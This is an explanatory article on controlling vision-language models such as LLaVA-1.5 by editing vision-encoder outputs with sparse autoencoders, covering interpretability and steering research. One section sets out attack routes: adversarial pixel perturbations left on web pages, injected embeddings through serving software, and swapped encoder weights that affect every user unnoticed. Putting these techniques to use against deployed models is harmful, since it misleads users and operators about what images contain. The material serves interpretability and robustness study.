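# Controlling a Multimodal Model Through Its Vision Encoder Alone

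## How an image reaches the language model, and where one can intervene

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or the answer to a question about a scanned form. Most combine two neural networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors (lists of numbers), and a language model reads those vectors along with the user's question and writes the answer. The two networks usually come from separate training runs and use vectors of different sizes, so a small third network, the projector, converts the encoder's vectors into the kind the language model uses. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the same division into encoder, connecting mechanism and language model across modern designs.

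In such a system, the language model receives information about the image only through the encoder's output. Someone who can change that output can therefore change what the model writes about a picture without changing the language model. It is less clear how much control this gives. A person might be able to make a model report a dog that is not there but still be unable to make it write a particular sentence. Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research released in October 2023. It is small and dated by the standards of late 2026, but its parts connect in about the simplest way possible, and newer designs are easiest to understand by how they differ from it.

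### One image through LLaVA-1.5

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the model from CLIP ViT-L, an encoder that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions, and Vicuna v1.5, a chat model based on Meta's Llama 2. The software converts the image to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. This gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, the same number that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports for this encoder. The encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers and adds information about the patch's position.

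These vectors then pass through 24 layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds a weighted mixture of the other vectors to each vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector that began as a square of brown fur also carries information about the dog around it, and often about the rest of the scene, so its content is only loosely tied to the patch at its position.

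LLaVA takes its patch vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer, so editing the last layer has no effect in LLaVA. The default settings in Hugging Face's *LLaVa* documentation count the second-to-last layer as layer −2. The choice goes back to the first LLaVA model. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the two layers on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and got 90.92% right with the second-to-last layer and 89.96% with the last. They guessed that CLIP's last layer focuses more on global properties of the image and less on local detail. LLaVA also drops CLIP's 577th vector, which summarizes the whole image.

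The projector then converts each patch vector separately into a visual token, a vector of the same size as those that represent words in Vicuna-7B. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the projector has two layers, the first mapping 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and the second mapping 4,096 to 4,096, according to *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). Together they have about 21 million weights. (Visual tokens in the 13-billion-parameter version have 5,120 numbers, according to *ViCA* (2026).) The software inserts the 576 visual tokens into the prompt at the image's position, and Vicuna-7B's 32 layers process them and the word tokens as one sequence.

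The encoder never receives the question, so it produces the same patch vectors for a picture whether the user asks about the weather or the dog, and an edit intended for one question applies to all of them. Its output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 589,824 numbers in total, which is more than the 338,688 colour values in the resized image. But the projector computes the 4,096 numbers in each visual token from only 1,024, so edits made before the projector cannot produce most of the vectors the language model could in principle accept.

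Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen throughout the training of the first LLaVA. They trained the projector alone on 595,000 captioned images, and then the projector and the language model together on 158,000 instructions with answers. LLaVA-1.5 follows the same two stages with more data in the second. The CLIP inside it is therefore the same network that anyone can download, and a tool built for the public copy works on LLaVA without adjustment.

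### Features and sparse autoencoders

To make the encoder's output indicate a dog, someone must choose which of its 1,024 numbers to change. Each position in the vector is a neuron, and changing a single neuron is often a poor way to control the output because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both mobile phones and rulers.

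The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) describes as the idea that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If any one image contains only a few concepts, a network can give each concept its own direction and tolerate the slight overlap. A single neuron then takes part in many directions and so responds to many concepts. This remains a hypothesis, and it does not imply that every neuron responds to many concepts, but it explains why researchers in this field look for features, which are directions in the vector space that each tend to stand for one concept.

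A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions without anyone listing the concepts in advance. It takes a patch vector v and computes a list of activations a, one per feature, nearly all of them zero. From that list it rebuilds an approximation v̂ of the original vector:

a = ReLU(E(v − b))

v̂ = Da + b

Here E and D are matrices and b is a vector, all learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column k of D is the direction of feature k, and the activation aₖ is the amount of that feature in the vector. Training adjusts E, D and b over a very large number of patch vectors so as to minimise

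L(v) = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the sum of the activations, penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Many recent SAEs, including those of Ferrando and colleagues, drop the penalty and instead keep the K largest activations, setting the rest to zero.

The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* have 1 to 64 times as many features as the vector has numbers, so up to 65,536 for CLIP, and about 20 features are active at a time. In LLaVA, the SAE sits after layer 22. If CLIP's 24 layers are counted from zero, that is the second-to-last layer, where the projector takes its input.

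Setting aₖ to a new value α moves the rebuilt vector by (α − aₖ) times column k of D and leaves every other feature's contribution unchanged. Passing the rebuilt vector to the projector introduces the SAE's reconstruction error, even without an edit. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the original vector, which keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture. The SAE's loss rewards short, accurate descriptions of the vectors and doesn't refer to human concepts, so researchers have to establish afterwards whether feature k means "dog" to a person.

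### Three interventions and the access they need

The most direct intervention is to edit the vectors while the model runs, which requires control over the computation. Anyone with suitable hardware has that control if the model is open-weight, meaning the developer publishes its trained weights. If the model is closed, the developer has that control but ordinary users do not.

Some serving software allows intervention between the encoder and the language model. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, can accept vectors that a client has computed elsewhere in place of an image. vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* page describes the option as off by default and warns that input of the wrong shape may crash the engine: "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" These vectors are the size the language model uses, so they are visual tokens from after the projector, and a client with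 this access is not bound by the projector's limit. Operators can also run the encoder as a separate worker, as NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* documentation describes for its Dynamo serving system. Whoever controlled that worker could edit the vectors of every image without access to the language model.

Altering the image requires much less access than direct editing. Any user can submit a picture, and an outsider can leave one on a web page that a model will later read. Finding the right alteration is harder. Attackers commonly compute it from the encoder's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the output. This requires a copy of the encoder or something close to it, which public encoders such as CLIP provide. Altering the image also gives attackers less control than direct editing. Most attacks cap the change to any pixel value, a limit called the perturbation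 budget, so that the picture still looks normal. Even without a cap, 338,688 pixel values cannot control 589,824 output numbers independently, so most possible sets of patch vectors correspond to no image.

Replacing the encoder's weights changes the output for every image and every user until somebody notices. It requires write access to the model's files, which the developer and the operator have. Someone who publishes a modified model for others to download has, in effect, the same access. Standard architectures make the weights easy to swap. Google's *SigLIP 2* (2025) deliberately keeps the architecture of its predecessor, SigLIP, so that existing users can exchange the weights. But the projector and the language model were trained on the old encoder's vectors, so a replacement that represents images differently would produce confused answers unless its maker had trained it to match the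 old outputs on ordinary pictures or retrained the projector.

With any of these interventions, making the output wrong is much easier than making the model say a chosen thing. For an intervention on pixels, let f(x) be the encoder's output for an image x, and let δ be the change to the image. An untargeted attack looks for a small δ that moves f(x + δ) far from f(x), and many directions work. A targeted attack tries to bring f(x + δ) close to a chosen target t, such as the encoder's output for another picture. Even a perfect match only determines which picture the language model receives, and the wording of the answer still depends on the question and the language model. Published attacks produce wrong answers far more reliably than chosen ones, and a high rate of wrong answers is not evidence that an attacker can choose the answer.

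### Designs that change what an edit can do

Google's Gemma 3 follows LLaVA's overall design but compresses the encoder's output. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how it turns an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patch vectors, then averages blocks of 16 to produce 256 visual tokens. An edit to a single patch is therefore reduced to one-sixteenth of its strength, while the same edit to every patch keeps its full strength. InternVL3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, also produces 256 tokens from a 448 × 448 view. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), it combines each 2 × 2 block into one token by rearranging the numbers without averaging them. Both model families can also split a large picture into several views and encode each separately, in which case an edit has to cover all of them.

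Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision (2024) uses extra layers inside the language model to bring the encoder's output into the text vectors through cross-attention, rather than adding visual tokens to the sequence of words. Liu and colleagues had mentioned an earlier version of this design, from DeepMind's Flamingo, as a more sophisticated alternative to their projector. Because the encoder's output enters at several depths, results from LLaVA need to be tested again on this kind of model.

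Alibaba's Qwen3-VL passes image information to the language model by four routes. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder's final vectors enter as visual tokens. Through a method called DeepStack, the model also takes vectors from three intermediate encoder levels, converts each set with its own projector, and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. Editing only the encoder's final output leaves the other three routes unchanged.

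In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of route matters, using 64 photographs. They recoloured an object from red to blue, sent the blue version's features through one route and the original's through the other, and asked for the object's colour. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% of the answers changed when the blue features entered at the input, and none changed when they entered at the later layers. In the original DeepStack model, 5% changed with blue features at the input and 63% with blue features at the later layers. The right place to edit therefore depends on the model, even within one design. Features at the later layers can still affect Qwen3-VL's answers. On synthetic images of stripes, conflicting features there switched 20% of the 32B model's answers when the main image was clean and 81%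 when it was slightly blurred. These interventions produced a chosen answer, but only about simple properties such as colour and stripe direction.

Not every model uses DeepStack. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) states that DeepStack sped up training without meaningful gains on benchmarks, and that the final model does not include it.

Models also differ in whether the encoder stays frozen while the language model learns to use it. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a single SigLIP encoder, frozen during training and shared by the 4B, 12B and 27B models, so an encoder feature found in one exists unchanged in the other two. Google first fine-tuned this encoder on visual-assistant data, so it differs slightly from the public SigLIP. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same practice, with a 150-million-parameter encoder for the two smallest models and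 a 550-million-parameter one for the larger models except the 12B.

InternVL3, by contrast, trains the encoder and language model jointly, as Ferrando and colleagues note. Qwen3-VL does the same after first training only the projector. Its encoder starts as SigLIP 2 and is then trained with the rest of the model on more than two trillion tokens. This is no obstacle for someone with the full weights, which include the adapted encoder, but someone with only the public SigLIP 2 has an approximation of uncertain quality. Neither practice has prevailed. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which covers a model for search and retrieval, describes the results of earlier comparisons as mixed and reports large gains on its own multimodal tasks from training the Gemma 4 encoder further.

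Some recent models have no separate encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) identifies Gemma 4 12B and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as the first large open-weight models of this kind to handle text, images and audio together. Gemma 4 12B projects squares of 48 × 48 pixels directly into vectors of 3,840 numbers. The smaller Inkling passes squares of 40 × 40 pixels through a four-layer network. The early layers of the language model do the work of an encoder, so editing visual features there means editing the language model itself. Control through the encoder alone therefore doesn't apply to these models, though one can still alter the image.

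Public encoder-free models now rely on the arrangement of a page about as much as recent models with an encoder do. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured how much worse a model predicts the text that goes with a document image when the image's patches are shuffled. The loss rose by 0.53 to 0.76 nats, a unit of prediction error, in the encoder-free models and by 0.65 to 0.82 in those with an encoder. They also trained a small decoder behind a frozen SigLIP 2. It predicted 90% of the digits in answers about documents when it had the image, and still 62% when it had a plain grey image instead. The decoder therefore predicted a good part of the text from the words alone, and that part did not depend on the encoder's output.

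OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how images enter their closed flagship models. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a model has a separate encoder, whether that encoder began as a public one, or how much training has changed it since. Of the three interventions, they can use only one, which is altering the image.

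## Choosing a layer and finding features to edit

Someone who wants LLaVA to report a dog can choose from tens of thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. These features depend on the layer the autoencoder is trained on, whether it is trained on patch vectors or CLIP's summary of the whole image, the training images, and the dictionary size. Obtaining the features is easier than working out what each one represents and whether the language model will respond to it.

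### Which layer

In LLaVA-1.5, an edit must be made at CLIP's second-to-last layer or earlier. An edit at that layer goes straight to the projector. An earlier edit passes through the remaining layers, where attention spreads it to other patches and later steps may strengthen or weaken it. In Qwen3-VL, several intermediate layers of the vision encoder also feed the language model, so an edit must come before the first of them to reach every path into the language model.

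Clear features exist at many depths. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* compares SAEs at layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 of CLIP ViT-L and at its final output. It scores each feature by how similar the images that activate it are. At every depth, the best feature in the widest dictionary got a perfect score. Because this result covers only the best of tens of thousands of features, it gives no reason to prefer one layer over another.

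The kind of concept that features represent does change with depth. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on every layer of DINOv2, a 40-layer encoder that learned from images without captions. They found little feature activity in the early layers. They then used ImageNet, a standard photo collection whose 1,000 classes belong to a tree of broader categories, to look for features that respond to every member of one category and nothing else. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. At layer 36, 90 features matched a broader category exactly, including whales, warships and woodwind instruments. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features covered more than 99% of their category, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of DINOv2's 61,440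 neurons. Later layers are therefore the better place to look for a feature that represents whales in general rather than one species.

The best layer may also depend on the property. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) switched off features that were distorting the classifications of CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller encoder with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Layers 7 and 8 worked best when blond hair was distorting predictions of gender, and layer 2 worked best when the background was distorting predictions about birds. When they accepted a small loss of accuracy on other groups of pictures, the best layer for backgrounds (5) was still earlier than the best layer for hair (9). They suspect that a diffuse property such as a watery background is easiest to isolate before later layers mix it with everything else. The evidence is thin,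 because without accepting that loss they raised accuracy on the hardest group of bird pictures only from 22.4% to 24.6%, even at the best layer.

### Whole-image vector or patch vectors

LLaVA drops CLIP's summary vector and uses only the patch vectors, but much of the evidence on feature quality comes from summary vectors. Olson and colleagues used them for DINOv2. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* uses them to compare layers and sizes. It uses patch vectors, two random ones per picture, only for the SAE that goes into LLaVA.

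Joseph and colleagues counted the active features in SAEs with no fixed limit on that number. They found 300 to 700 per patch, with more in the centre of the picture than at the edges. GPT-2, a small language model, has 20 to 50 per word token. An SAE that keeps around 20 activations per patch, as the one in LLaVA does, may therefore leave out much of what the patch vector holds. The summary vector had few active features in the early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7.

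In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) separated features that follow local content from features that depend on the wider image. For each feature, they cut two crops, shifted by one patch, from each of the five images that activate it most, and compared where the feature was active in the area the crops share. The pixels there are identical, so a feature that detects something local should stay in place. In the last layer of the CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses, one past the layer LLaVA reads, 22,323 of the SAE's 32,768 features mostly stayed in place and 10,445 moved. The features that moved were most active in outlier patches, the few patches whose vectors have unusually large values. These patches tend to be in plain background and summarize the scene.

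Local features carry most of the information about what is where in a picture. When Ro and colleagues subtracted them, the score of a simple classifier that labels each region of a picture fell from 24.9 to 15.5. Subtracting the other group of features lowered it only to 24.0. They also note that a feature labeled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or mainly to its fur. If it responds mainly to fur, an edit that uses it could give the language model the texture of fur without a dog.

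### Training images and dictionary size

The SAEs for LLaVA, Gemma 3 and InternVL3 discussed here were all trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. When Ferrando and colleagues grouped the features of Gemma 3's encoder by description, they found clusters for animals, human figures, foliage, vehicles and clothing, which is roughly what one would expect from ImageNet. None of these teams trained on scanned forms or screenshots, so it is unclear how well such features would work for changing how a model reads a document.

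Training SAEs on pictures from the task helped little. Joseph and colleagues trained some SAEs on ImageNet and others on the celebrity or bird pictures. With 64 active features per vector and the more lenient rule, the best accuracy on the hardest group of celebrity pictures was 86.1% with the SAE trained on celebrities and 84.4% with the one trained on ImageNet. For birds, it was 30.2% with the SAE trained on birds and 30.8% with the one trained on ImageNet.

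A larger dictionary has more clear features, but beyond a certain size, a smaller share of its features are clear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, clarity rose overall until the dictionary had four times as many features as the vector has numbers, and then fell, though the number of clear features kept growing. A large dictionary is therefore better for finding one particular concept. Features were clearest when only one was active per vector, but the SAE then captured only 31% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 67% with 20 active features and 75% with 50.

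Many features in a large dictionary may also be dead, meaning that no image activates them. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several kinds of SAE with 65,536 features on the same CLIP layer. In an ordinary SAE that keeps the largest activations, 52,965 features were dead. In a Matryoshka SAE, which must rebuild the vector from small parts of its dictionary as well as from the whole, only four features were dead. The Matryoshka features steered LLaVA slightly less well, with an average score of 0.203 against 0.241 on the measure described below.

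Smaller dictionaries can be enough. Ferrando and colleagues used 8,192 features, of which 7,690 were active and about 5,000 had descriptions that passed their quality checks. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies false alarms about hazards at construction sites, uses a dictionary only four times as wide as the vectors.

### Matching features to concepts

Matching features to properties is fairly simple with labelled pictures. Joseph and colleagues split their pictures into those that show a property and those that don't, and kept the features whose average activation was higher in the first group by more than a set margin. They found features for misleading text in images the same way. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* ranks features by how well their activation separates pictures with a label, such as "worker" or "excavator",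 from pictures without it, then repeats the measurement on held-out pictures. The repeat is useful because, among thousands of features, a few will fit almost any label by luck.

CLIP can label features when no labelled pictures are available. Kulkarni and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect, which needs a set of pictures and a list of words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each picture, and CLIP-Dissect compares these scores with the feature's activations on the same pictures. The word whose scores most closely match the activations becomes the feature's label, and the closeness of the match is the feature's interpretability score. CLIP-Dissect always picks a word from the list, so it mislabels a feature for anything outside the list with the closest match.

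Both methods start from pictures and record which features respond, but someone editing features needs to know how increasing a feature changes the output.

### Features that move CLIP's own classification

Joseph and colleagues measured this for CLIP. They took a vocabulary of 5,000 words and had CLIP's text encoder turn each into a vector. For an image i, CLIP's similarity to every word v can be converted into probabilities Pᵢ(v) that add up to 1. They then set a feature f to a fixed strength across all patches and calculated the new probabilities P̃ᵢ(v). Over N images, the steerability of the feature is

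S_f = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ (P̃ᵢ(v) − Pᵢ(v))²

The paper prints the formula without the sum over words, but its explanation relies on that sum. Because of the square, the score falls as the effect spreads over more words. If a feature moves all the probability to one word that had almost none before, the score is about 1, but if it moves it evenly to ten words, each contributes 0.1² and the total is 0.1. Joseph and colleagues called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, so a feature passes if its effect is concentrated on fewer than about ten words. They used a strength of 150, beyond which nothing further changed.

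Of 12,000 features sampled from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 were perfectly steerable, such as one that sent all the probability to the word "dragon". The sampled features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a sample of CLIP's own neurons gave access to about 50.

That comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are. Each sample was a quarter of the total, or roughly 12,000 features but only 192 neurons. Joseph and colleagues report that similar proportions of features and neurons are steerable, so the SAE's advantage is that it has many more directions to choose from.

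The score also doesn't account for what the words mean. A feature that splits its effect between "carrot" and "organization" scores as well as one that splits it between two synonyms. A feature can also be coherent even if no single word in the vocabulary matches it. For example, one feature pushed up "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground" together without favoring any one of them.

More importantly, these figures measure CLIP's own classification, not a language model's text. CLIP classifies with its summary vector, which LLaVA discards, so a feature that makes CLIP classify an image as "dragon" might not change LLaVA's caption.

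### Features that change LLaVA's answer

Kulkarni and colleagues ran the test on LLaVA-1.5 itself. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 features on the layer that the projector reads. Then they gave LLaVA a white image, set one feature to a high value on every patch, and asked, "What is shown in this image? Use exactly one word!" A separate language model turned the answer and the feature's CLIP-Dissect label into vectors, and the steerability score is the similarity between them. So a feature with a wrong label scores badly even if it steers consistently.

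Kulkarni and colleagues divided the features at the average of each score. Of these features, 18.8% were above average on both interpretability and steerability, and 19.9% were above average on interpretability but below average on steerability. These shares are relative, because some features will fall below average however good the dictionary is. The researchers also tried a fixed cut-off for steerability, the average score of CLIP's own neurons (0.173), while still dividing interpretability at the features' average.

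| Group of features | Steering cut-off: average feature | Steering cut-off: average CLIP neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, steers well | 18.8% | 29.1% |
| Interpretable, steers poorly | 19.9% | 9.6% |
| Hard to interpret, steers well | 25.0% | 43.4% |
| Neither | 36.3% | 17.9% |

With the second cut-off, 73% of the features steer better than a typical neuron, but about a quarter of the interpretable ones don't. The percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, but under both, a clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature will change the answer. Using the averages, results were similar for a newer LLaVA variant with a DINOv2 encoder and Google's Gemma 2 as the language model, where 19.8% of features were above average on both scores.

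Steerability also seems to depend on the model that receives the edited vectors. Kulkarni and colleagues scored the steerability of 1,329 concepts in LLaVA and in UnCLIP, which generates pictures from CLIP vectors, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.06. The two systems use different versions of CLIP and different layers, so the receiving model may not be the only reason for the difference. Even so, choosing a feature for LLaVA based on its effect in another system would be unwise.

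### Concepts the dictionary lacks

Sometimes no feature matches the desired concept. Kulkarni and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to assign concepts from several lists to the SAE's 65,536 features, then measured the percentage of each list that matched at least one feature. This was 96.3% for a list of 1,197 basic visual concepts, and 72.8% and 55.3% for two longer lists of concepts related to ImageNet, the SAE's training data. It was 61.9% for a list of 3,000 common English words and 28.0% for a list of 20,000.

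The fall to 28% is partly because each feature gets only one label, so near-synonyms on a long list cannot share a feature, and partly because many common words do not name anything visible. The number of matched words still rose, from 1,153 on the shortest list to 5,596 on the longest. The gaps in the ImageNet lists are harder to explain this way. These figures count a concept as matched if a feature has its label, so the share of concepts that someone could put into LLaVA's answer is probably lower.

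To address this, they remove weak features and add the missing concepts. They keep and freeze the 30,000 features with the highest sum of interpretability and steerability scores. They then train a small extra network with one unit for each user-requested concept missing from those features, about 2,200 in their main test. Training pushes each unit to match CLIP's score for how well its concept fits a picture, which avoids the need for human labels. It also requires the same concepts to appear when the rebuilt vector is fed back through the network, which is meant to make the units work for steering as well as description.

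In LLaVA-1.5, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and average steerability on the white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250. Most of the steerability gain comes from removing features. The kept features average 0.252, the discarded features 0.162, and the added concepts 0.219. The added concepts therefore steer slightly better than the original dictionary's average, but not as well as the kept features. The SAE had failed to find these concepts, and they may be harder to represent. Selecting features by the same score that measures success makes some improvement certain. With the DINOv2 encoder and Gemma 2, steerability rose only from 0.177 to 0.189.

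### Asking the language model what a feature is

Ferrando and colleagues use the language model to label the features. They give the encoder a plain white image, add one feature's direction at every position, and prompt the language model to describe in a sentence the element that the image highlights. The label therefore describes the model's output when the feature is active, which is close to what someone editing the features wants to know. The method needs one run of the model per feature and no example pictures.

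They compared this with the usual procedure of showing the model the five images that activate a feature most and asking it to describe what they have in common. To score a description, they used an image generator to make pictures from it and measured how often these activated the feature more strongly than a random ImageNet photograph did, so chance is 0.5. In a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, labels from injection scored 0.675, while labels from top images with the active regions marked by a heat map scored 0.791. For InternVL3, the scores were 0.655 and 0.775. Showing the model the top images while turning up the feature produced the best labels, which scored 0.838 for Gemma 3 and 0.833 for InternVL3. Later layers may suit injection better, since it reached 0.773 on its own at three-quarters of the depth of Gemma 3's encoder.

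Labels from top images have a natural advantage on this test because it measures whether a description predicts what will activate the feature. For editing, what the language model writes once the feature is active matters more, and injection shows that directly. The two kinds of label are also useful together, since Ferrando and colleagues found that labels from top images were better when they resembled the label from injection.

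The descriptions depend on the feature, not just on the prompt. On a sample of 1,000 features from Gemma 3, real features scored 0.691, random directions of the same length 0.439, and permuted feature directions 0.448. Another measure, CLIP's similarity between a description and the top images, hardly separates real features from random directions (0.186 against 0.179), so it should carry little weight.

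A bigger language model gives better descriptions. With the encoder unchanged, scores rose from Gemma 3 4B to 12B to 27B. But when Ferrando and colleagues showed the models the white image with no feature added, the two smaller ones described a blank space, while the 27B described a bird in flight. Anyone who uses the largest model for labelling should check what it reports without the edit.

Labels from top images err in their own way, typically by naming the animal when the feature stands for the branches around it. Ferrando and colleagues looked at 300 features for which injection gave a background description that fitted much better than the label from top images. In InternVL3, labels from heat-mapped images named an animal for 125 of these features, and hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced that number to 19. They picked these features because the two methods disagreed, so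 the error is less common across the whole dictionary, but hiding the inactive parts is an easy precaution.

### Choosing a feature for "toiletries"

Suppose someone wants LLaVA-1.5 to mention toiletries and uses the SAE that Kulkarni and colleagues trained for this model. CLIP-Dissect labels at least two of the SAE's features "toiletries", numbers 59466 and 27760. Both remained after pruning, so they are in the better half of the dictionary on the combined score.

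Neither feature worked. With feature 59466 turned up and all the others set to zero, LLaVA's one-word answer was "kitchen". With feature 27760 turned up and the others left as the white image had set them, the answer was "strawberry". Perhaps the first feature responds to rows of bottles and jars, which are as common in kitchens as in bathrooms, and "toiletries" was just the closest word on the list. "Strawberry" is harder to explain. Viewing the top images with the inactive regions hidden would show whether the labels are wrong, and asking an open question over a blank image would show what else the features add to the answer.

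Trying a neighbouring concept may be quicker. In the same tests, feature 2610 had the label "bathroom", and LLaVA gave that answer. This feature is not quite what the person wanted, but it is probably the better one to start from.

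## Making the edit and setting its strength

Choosing a feature such as "bathroom" sets the direction in which to move the patch vectors, but researchers must still decide how far to move them and whether to move every patch by the same amount. They mostly clamp the feature's activation to a fixed value, add a multiple of its direction, or scale its existing activation.

### Clamping, adding and scaling

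As before, v is a patch vector, v̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and aₖ is the activation of feature k. Let dₖ be the feature's direction and e = v̂ − v the reconstruction error. The projector then receives one of these vectors in place of v:

Clamping to α: v′ = v̂ + (α − aₖ)dₖ = v + (α − aₖ)dₖ + e

Adding with strength s: v′ = v + s dₖ

Scaling by γ: v′ = v̂ + (γ − 1)aₖdₖ = v + (γ − 1)aₖdₖ + e

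Suppose vectors have two numbers instead of 1,024, and dₖ is (0.6, 0.8). One patch has the vector (2.0, 1.0), which the SAE rebuilds as (1.9, 1.2), with aₖ = 0.5. Clamping the feature to 10 moves the rebuilt vector by 9.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.7, 7.6), to (7.6, 8.8). The total change from the original vector is (5.6, 7.8), which is the intended move plus the reconstruction error of (−0.1, 0.2). In a patch where the feature is inactive, the intended move is the full 10 × (0.6, 0.8).

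| Edit | Intended move where aₖ = 0.5 | Intended move where aₖ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 10 | (5.7, 7.6) | (6.0, 8.0) |
| Add with strength 10 | (6.0, 8.0) | (6.0, 8.0) |
| Scale by −0.5 | (−0.45, −0.6) | none |

Clamping gives every patch the same amount of the feature, which erases the information about where the concept was in the picture. Adding keeps the differences between patches. Scaling changes only the patches where the feature is already active, so it can weaken a concept but cannot insert one that is absent. A negative γ makes the feature's contribution to the vector negative rather than just removing it. An SAE with ReLU never produces negative activations, so the language model has probably received few vectors like that.

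Clamping a feature to zero removes its contribution. Joseph and colleagues did this to 495 of 49,152 features in CLIP's last layer so that misleading words placed in a picture would influence its classification less. Accuracy on three sets of such pictures rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points.

Clamping can also weaken the concept it is meant to strengthen, if α is lower than the activation a patch already has. *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods for language models, includes a variant that clamps only activations below the target. It performed about as well as ordinary clamping.

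The effect of a given α depends on how the SAE scales its features. Doubling the length of dₖ and halving every activation of feature k would leave all reconstructions the same, but a clamp to 100 would then move the vector twice as far. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), also about language models, avoids this problem by setting s to a coefficient times the feature's highest activation on the training data. A coefficient of 1 then adds as much of the feature as its strongest training example contained. Published strengths for vision encoders, such as the 150 that Joseph and colleagues used, are mostly raw activations, so the same number can produce a weaker or stronger edit in a different SAE.

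Edits inside the language model can depend on the user's question, but edits to the encoder's output can do so only if the person making them also sees the question. In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the visual tokens at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A small added network picks groups of features that fit the question, and the method strengthens them only at the patches where they are most active. Together with a second edit at layer 20, this raised the score on CV-Bench, a test of counting and spatial judgement, from 78.5 to 81.6.

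### The SAE's own error

After a feature is clamped or scaled, a changed answer could come from the edit or from the SAE's reconstruction error. A comparison with the untouched model can't separate the two, so the right control is a run in which the vectors pass through the SAE with no feature changed. The edited and control vectors then differ by exactly (α − aₖ)dₖ at each patch.

The error can be large. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that, at the layer LLaVA reads, the widest SAE of the type it uses for steering captures 76.6% of the variation in CLIP's whole-image vectors. With 23.4% left over, the error is typically about 48% as long (the square root of 0.234) as a vector's distance from the average vector. The SAE inserted into LLaVA works on patch vectors, so its error may differ.

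Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, measured how much less accurately CLIP itself classifies images when an SAE's unedited reconstruction replaces the summary vector. With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, fell from 61.1% to about 58%. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 56.6% to 36% when they replaced the vector in the last layer and to 31% when they replaced it in every layer. Accuracy fell even though the SAEs had trained on images from the same collections.

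One remedy is to add the error back after the edit, as *AxBench* does when it clamps features in language models. The result is v + (α − aₖ)dₖ, which is the original vector plus the intended change. Chatzoudis and colleagues get the same benefit by subtracting one reconstruction from another. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering (VS2), multiplies all of the image's active features by γ, rebuilds the vector with and without that change, and adds only the difference u to the original vector x:

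u = (γDa + b) − (Da + b) = (γ − 1)Da

x′ = x + λu

Here λ sets the edit's strength. VS2 then rescales x′ to the length of x, so the edit changes the vector's direction but not its length.

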